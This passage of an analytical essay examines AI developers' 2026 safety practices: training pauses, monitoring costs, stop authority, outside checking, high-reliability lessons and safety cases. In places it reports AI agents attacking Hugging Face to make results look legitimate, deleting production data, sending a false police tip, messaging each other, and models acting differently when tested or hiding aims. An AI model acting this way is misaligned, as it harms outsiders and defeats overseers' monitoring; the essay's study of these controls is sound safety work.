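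The company's response is more encouraging. In June, its on-call staff let a run continue despite a security alert. In September, the company stopped work on all its most capable models after one model gained limited internet access. This is better evidence of a change in practice than any of the published rules, but it came only two months after a very public failure, when almost any company would be careful. As the Navy found with SUBSAFE, people may become complacent again after years without an accident.

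### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A month later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In October, as described earlier, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

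On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. In February, Anthropic had weakened its written commitment by dropping its firm promise to stop, but its practice had become more cautious by November. Because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could stop taking such precautions without breaking a rule.

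As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. This gives staff some time to find faults in a model before it influences its successors. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

### What the precautions cost and how much time they buy

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it, though the figure varies widely between tasks. A team with a fixed computing budget could therefore do about 20% more of the same work without monitoring, so teams will still be tempted to skip it after people stop talking about the Hugging Face breach.

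The pauses also slow developers down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company now wants all developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds, but it has not decided what the first threshold should be. Shared rules would give companies less room to use less careful rivals as an excuse, and would be harder for any one company to loosen.

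Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it says this is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei may still be right about the commercial cost, since a late product can lose customers.

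The group expects more from waiting periods:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI advances | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only how far a precaution slows AI. But Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment. If its engineers used the time to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay was worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Anthropic could support the case for the delay by publishing what it improved.

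### Which rules outsiders can check

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural break between training runs, when it would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false public claim would be so damaging that somebody inside would probably expose it. That argument is reasonable but depends on staff being willing to speak, and most of the new rules are similarly hard to check.

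| Rule | What an outsider can see | What remains inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause | Whether OpenAI announces a change, as it promised | Whether its safeguards weaken without an announcement |
| Required monitoring | The published scope and estimated cost | Which runs have exemptions, and what the monitors miss |
| 30 minutes to clear an alert | The rule itself | How long staff take at night or before a release |
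| Output halted within 35 seconds | OpenAI's own figure | Results of drills and real stops |
| Dissent reports and vetoes | Who is supposed to have a veto | Whether anyone has used it, and what happened to them |
| Published findings after serious incidents | Whether a report follows an incident that is already public | Incidents that nobody outside has heard about |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Roughly when the next model comes out | When pretraining would otherwise have started |
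| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The promise | When researchers first use each model |

Companies could let outsiders check several of these rules without revealing valuable research. OpenAI could publish how many severe alerts it received each quarter and how many its teams cleared or paused within 30 minutes. To check the 14-day wait, an auditor would need only two dates for each model from Anthropic's computing records. Amodei has proposed that the law require every frontier developer to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports the idea. These evaluators could read the computing records and ask the head of safety in private whether a veto had ever seemed too damaging to use.

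## Which findings apply to teams running AI agents

Many of the developers' new rules resemble routines from older industries. OpenAI's staff must now pause a run unless they can clear a severe alert, much as a sailor on an aircraft carrier could halt flights on suspicion. But the older routines worked under conditions that teams running agents meet only in part. Researchers have measured few of these routines in AI teams, so most claims about whether they will work there are still based on analogy.

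### Six findings and the conditions they depend on

| Finding from older industries | Condition it depends on | Whether agent teams meet it | Basis for this judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors who ask about safety make staff more careful | They talk often with the people whose habits matter | Mostly | Analogy |
| Authority to stop work prevents accidents | People can use it without permission or penalty, and stopping is safe | In part, at some developers | Companies' own accounts |
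| Protected reporting reveals hazards early | An independent body receives the reports and acts on them | Rarely | Laws and individual cases |
| Rehearsal prepares people for emergencies | The exercise resembles the emergency | They easily could, but some have not tried | Individual cases |
| Checklists prevent familiar mistakes | Somebody knows the right steps, and people carry them out | For access and backups, but not for unfamiliar behaviour | Individual cases and analogy |
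| People can monitor automation | Faults are fairly common, and people have time to look for them | Rarely | Measured in a test and in usage records |

The findings on human monitoring have the best evidence from AI teams, and most of that evidence is discouraging. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. A company can improve the conditions for monitoring by sending people fewer requests or by planting faults for them to find, but the evidence for both remedies comes mainly from studies using baggage images and flight simulators.

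Zohar's method of giving feedback to supervisors should be easy to copy, because engineers have supervisors too. The effect may be weaker, though, because workers in Zohar's workshop who didn't wear earplugs damaged their own hearing, while an engineer who approves a bad command usually harms someone else. In the car rental case, it was customers who arrived to find no record of their rentals.

Authority to stop suits training runs fairly well, because engineers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the last one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI companies could learn from past disasters, argues that permission to raise a concern helps only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, instead of debating it each time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this for severe alerts, but it does not help an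 engineer who has a concern but no alert, like the two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives about monitoring.

The same paper cites experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or colleagues saw it as a formality. OpenAI's dissent reports could have this problem unless the company chooses authors who doubt the safety argument.

OpenAI has also invited outside assessors to work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors and sets rules for settling disputes, speaking to employees and publishing results. The assessors' job is to evaluate models, safeguards and monitoring, so they are more like INPO's inspectors than the Navy's engineering office, which can refuse to approve a departure from the rules.

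Protected reporting is the routine that agent teams are furthest from reproducing. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, but engineers on agent teams have no equivalent outside body. Their reports usually go to their employer, which also decides their pay and career prospects.

Rehearsal and checklists need less outside help. Kroll and colleagues describe "chaos engineering", in which software teams deliberately cause failures in a live service to practise recovering from them, and the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists possible reasons. Before an agent starts work, a team could use a short checklist to establish what each password the agent can find would let it delete, and when somebody last restored a backup. These checks address the failures at Replit and PocketOS, but they would not have revealed that agents at OpenAI had begun to exchange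 messages, because a team cannot write a checklist step for behaviour it has not thought of.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents can act much faster than people respond. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in the half hour that OpenAI's staff are given to clear a severe alert, and 1,000 such agents take 360,000. Findings about alert, well-trained operators therefore apply mainly to harm that develops over hours or days, not to a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Older industries are still relevant to faster harm, since nuclear engineers long ago built reactors that shut down automatically.

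Models also change before people have much experience with them, whereas the aircraft on a carrier stayed much the same even as the crew kept changing. If an agent team keeps its people but changes its model, their knowledge of permissions, backups and one another's strengths remains useful, but their sense of which requests they can safely skim may not.

Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, which matters when a company has them check one another, as one sailor checks another's work. Suppose five agents vote on an answer and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If one fifth of each agent's mistakes come from a weakness that all five share, the majority is wrong about 1.1% of the time, roughly nine times as often. Adding more copies reduces only the effect of independent mistakes, so the majority's error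 rate cannot fall below 1%.

Unlike a weld or a valve, a model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions properly only when the software recognised an official test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Developers can likewise compare a model's test results with logs from everyday use. The size of this risk is still hard to estimate. When Anthropic's researchers gave one model clearer signs that its target was real, it still attacked, but this evidence comes from a single transcript.

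Finally, nobody needs a licence to run AI agents. Pilots, doctors and reactor operators need one to work, which guarantees some training and gives them a reason to refuse an unsafe order. Licensing also helps regulators encourage reporting, because the FAA can promise not to suspend the licence of a pilot who reports a mistake. No regulator can make that promise to an engineer who has no licence and mainly fears losing a job. Existing rules, such as the California law and European code that OpenAI (2026) wrote its governance framework to address, mostly place duties on companies.

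Kroll and colleagues point to a partial substitute for this protection. Leading AI researchers are in such demand that they can leave a company they consider careless, and some do. An engineer at a small software firm probably has less freedom to leave.

### What is easier with software

A team running agents can record almost every command and result, while an accident investigator often has to rely on damaged equipment and people's memories. Kroll and colleagues consider software easier to trace than many physical systems, but they note that developers often record the reasons for their decisions haphazardly, if at all. A company may therefore know exactly when it gave an agent wider access, but not why someone thought this was safe.

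This advantage could also shrink. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews for *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Such interviews are useful for finding possible problems early, but they produce forecasts. A company can check more directly whether it can still investigate its own systems by asking someone to reconstruct a recent near-miss from the logs alone.

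Software teams can also repeat an event after changing one safeguard, whereas an airline can test a new alarm on the same dangerous approach only in a simulator. OpenAI reran a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI could replay only the cases it already knew about, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the safeguards catch misbehaviour that nobody had noticed.

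A company can remove a permission from every agent in an afternoon, whereas an airline needs months to retrain its pilots. The similarity that makes copies of an agent fail together also lets a single repair, good or bad, reach all of them quickly.

These advantages weaken once an agent affects the outside world. Engineers can restore a test database, but they could not recall the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that isolated test environments, dry runs and rollbacks are much less useful for robots, because a simulation only estimates what will happen in a real room. Evidence from coding agents may therefore be a poor guide for companies whose agents control machinery.

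### Whether a company can build a safety culture

In the 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, David Manheim argued that audits and standards turn into box-ticking if people do not care about safety. Manheim wanted AI companies to build a safety culture but listed reasons it would be hard. People in AI disagreed about what the risks were. The harm was likely to be rare, delayed or suffered by others, so staff did not learn caution from their own work. Researchers brought norms of openness from universities, and start-ups prized speed. Airlines and hospitals reinforce their safety cultures with routines for present dangers, but Manheim thought most AI risks did not suit such routines.

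Agents have partly removed this last difficulty. They can already delete a database, and a team can practise restoring one every month. People who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe can still agree that an agent should not have a password it does not need. Manheim's point about who suffers has held up better, because the costs of the OpenAI and PocketOS incidents fell partly on outsiders, while the engineers involved faced little risk to their own safety.

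Manheim also contrasted AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where people understand that safety is essential and that a safety problem will stop everything. This overstates how reliably older industries stop. NASA's managers kept the shuttle flying after repeated foam strikes, and BP's managers celebrated low injury figures while equipment tests were overdue. AI companies have since stopped at times, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. The industries seem to differ in degree, and much of the difference comes from regulators, insurers and long experience of accidents.

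Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical that managers can create a culture at all. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture grows out of power, incentives and shared habits, and affects which safety actions people see as legitimate. A junior employee may feel free to object, but the objection changes nothing unless senior people will accept a short-term loss. Kroll and colleagues worry that documents, audits and official critics will become rituals if companies add them without changing who makes the decisions.

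By contrast, an aviation industry publication, Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Forum & Summit Insights* (2026), describes culture as "an engineered system" that people can observe, measure and reinforce. Zohar's trials offer some support for this view, because feedback to supervisors changed both what they said and how workers behaved. Boeing is an example in favour of those who doubt it, because many employees did not trust the reporting channel the company had created.

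The two views can be reconciled. Managers can change a practice directly, but whether people keep it up depends on what happens when it conflicts with other goals. Kroll and colleagues argue that error budgets work in software because executives commit in advance to delay new features when a service becomes unreliable, and because that commitment is deliberately hard to override. A company could set a similar limit for agents, such as not widening their permissions until the team has reviewed all of last month's near-misses. This is a reasonable design, though nobody has shown that it reduces agent incidents.

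*Unsafe at any AUC* is less convincing on how little about AI is new. (AUC is a score for how well a model sorts cases into categories.) The paper argues in general terms that older safety lessons still apply, and the PocketOS deletion fits that argument because ordinary weaknesses in access and backups made the damage possible. But the paper sets aside questions about AI as a danger in itself, so it says little about a model that behaves differently when tested. Perrow's objection about hindsight also applies, because much of the paper's evidence comes from disasters. The paper acknowledges the related difficulty that a lack of accidents does not prove a system safe, and it calls for research on whether new governance practices work.

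### What aviation specialists expect from AI assistants

Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, asked what AI would do to an industry that already has a strong safety culture. Kirwan used a 48-item questionnaire that air traffic organisations across Europe give their staff. One experienced assessor considered how a future AI assistant might change the answer to each item, two others reviewed the judgements independently, and all three then met to settle them. They expected the largest effects on colleagues' commitment to safety, just culture and reporting, and how people handle risk.

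One concern was that a controller may be blamed either for following bad advice from an assistant or for ignoring good advice. An engineer deciding whether an alert justifies stopping an expensive run is in a similar position. In a just culture, the organisation would judge the decision by what the engineer could reasonably have known at the time.

Another concern was that staff might come to see an assistant as a "snitch" for management if it acted as a "living" black box, which could record far more than investigators have today. Teams that run agents already have such recordings. If managers search them for people to discipline, engineers may move their honest discussions somewhere that isn't recorded.

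Kirwan's team rated the overall effect on managers' commitment to safety as low. That rating fits agent companies less well, because executives at Amazon set targets for the use of AI tools, and executives at OpenAI reportedly decided to go ahead with tests without better monitoring. Kirwan's assessors also thought managers might come to prefer an assistant to people, as a safety asset they could "turn up or down", which supports a higher rating.

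Kirwan calls the study speculative because it rests on three people's judgements about assistants that did not yet exist. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has since surveyed aviation professionals about a range of AI scenarios. According to Aerospace Testing International, respondents rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, about two thirds rejected at least one scenario, and many worried about losing skills. The survey measured attitudes to AI, not the effect of introducing it on safety.

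### Applying the principles to the agents themselves

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising groups of agents around ideas from management research, including the five principles of high-reliability organisations. Some agents would act as safety guards or compliance officers and criticise the others' work. For coding agents, "reluctance to simplify" would mean running the code before accepting a change, and "sensitivity to operations" would mean having several agents examine the critical parts of that change.

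The paper defines a principle as helpful if a system that follows it scores better, on average over a set of tasks, than the same system under a baseline. This is testable, but the paper is a proposal and does not report such a test for these principles. An average score could also hide the most important problem. A group of agents might complete more tasks but still delete something irreplaceable once in 100,000 runs.

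Their version of "preoccupation with failure" may even undermine the principle's purpose. They suggest giving a coding agent its highest reward when the whole program runs successfully, with little or no reward for the steps along the way. In human organisations, the principle means that people report small errors instead of hiding them. An agent rewarded only for final success has no obvious reason to admit a mistake. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to make their results look legitimate.

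*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) similarly uses the term "deference to expertise" for a design in which several agents attempt the same task and the system accepts their consensus. But in a high-reliability organisation the person who knows most takes the lead, even against the majority, and five copies of one model have much the same knowledge. Xian and colleagues report that debates among agents can become echo chambers if they go on too long. Both papers describe ways to reduce some agent errors, but *The Six Sigma Agent* warns that better reliability may lead people to rely on the system too much.

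### The dispute over safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that developers should adopt safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. They wrote that as models became more capable, developers would need to explain why a system was safe enough for a particular use, and that a safety case was one way to do so. OpenAI now treats safety cases as a goal for its training runs.

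Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify releasing a finished model, often on the grounds that tests found no dangerous ability or behaviour. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the argument. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism by requiring staff to make their safety argument before training continues.

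AI safety researchers also disagree about how writing a safety case affects the people who write it. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. For example, writing one draws attention to problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it, but a company that runs a million tasks a day would have about ten cases daily.

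Ryan Greenblatt worries about the opposite effect, that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for evidence that it is not. Greenblatt would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, and that their own field has long warned against "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision already made. Experience supports both sides. The official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, quoted by Kirwan, found deficiencies in the aircraft's safety case as well as failures of leadership.

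A further objection is that the evidence may never be strong enough. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers the chance that a model is scheming, meaning it hides its real aims from its developers. Its author might still put that chance at 3% even if the available evidence turned out to be very favourable. The developer would then need further arguments that cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. These numbers are one person's estimates, but they show how demanding a high standard would be. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* similarly doubts that anybody can give strong assurances about a system not built for formal verification.

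How serious these objections are depends on what the safety case has to establish. An engineer can check whether an agent's password allows it to delete a customer database, or whether a backup survives if the main storage disappears, but nobody can currently prove that a model has no hidden aims. If PocketOS had needed to show that its agent could not destroy production data, somebody would have had to find out what the agent's tokens allowed it to do. Safety cases therefore seem better suited to an agent's access and surroundings than to its motives, at least until researchers have better ways to examine the model.
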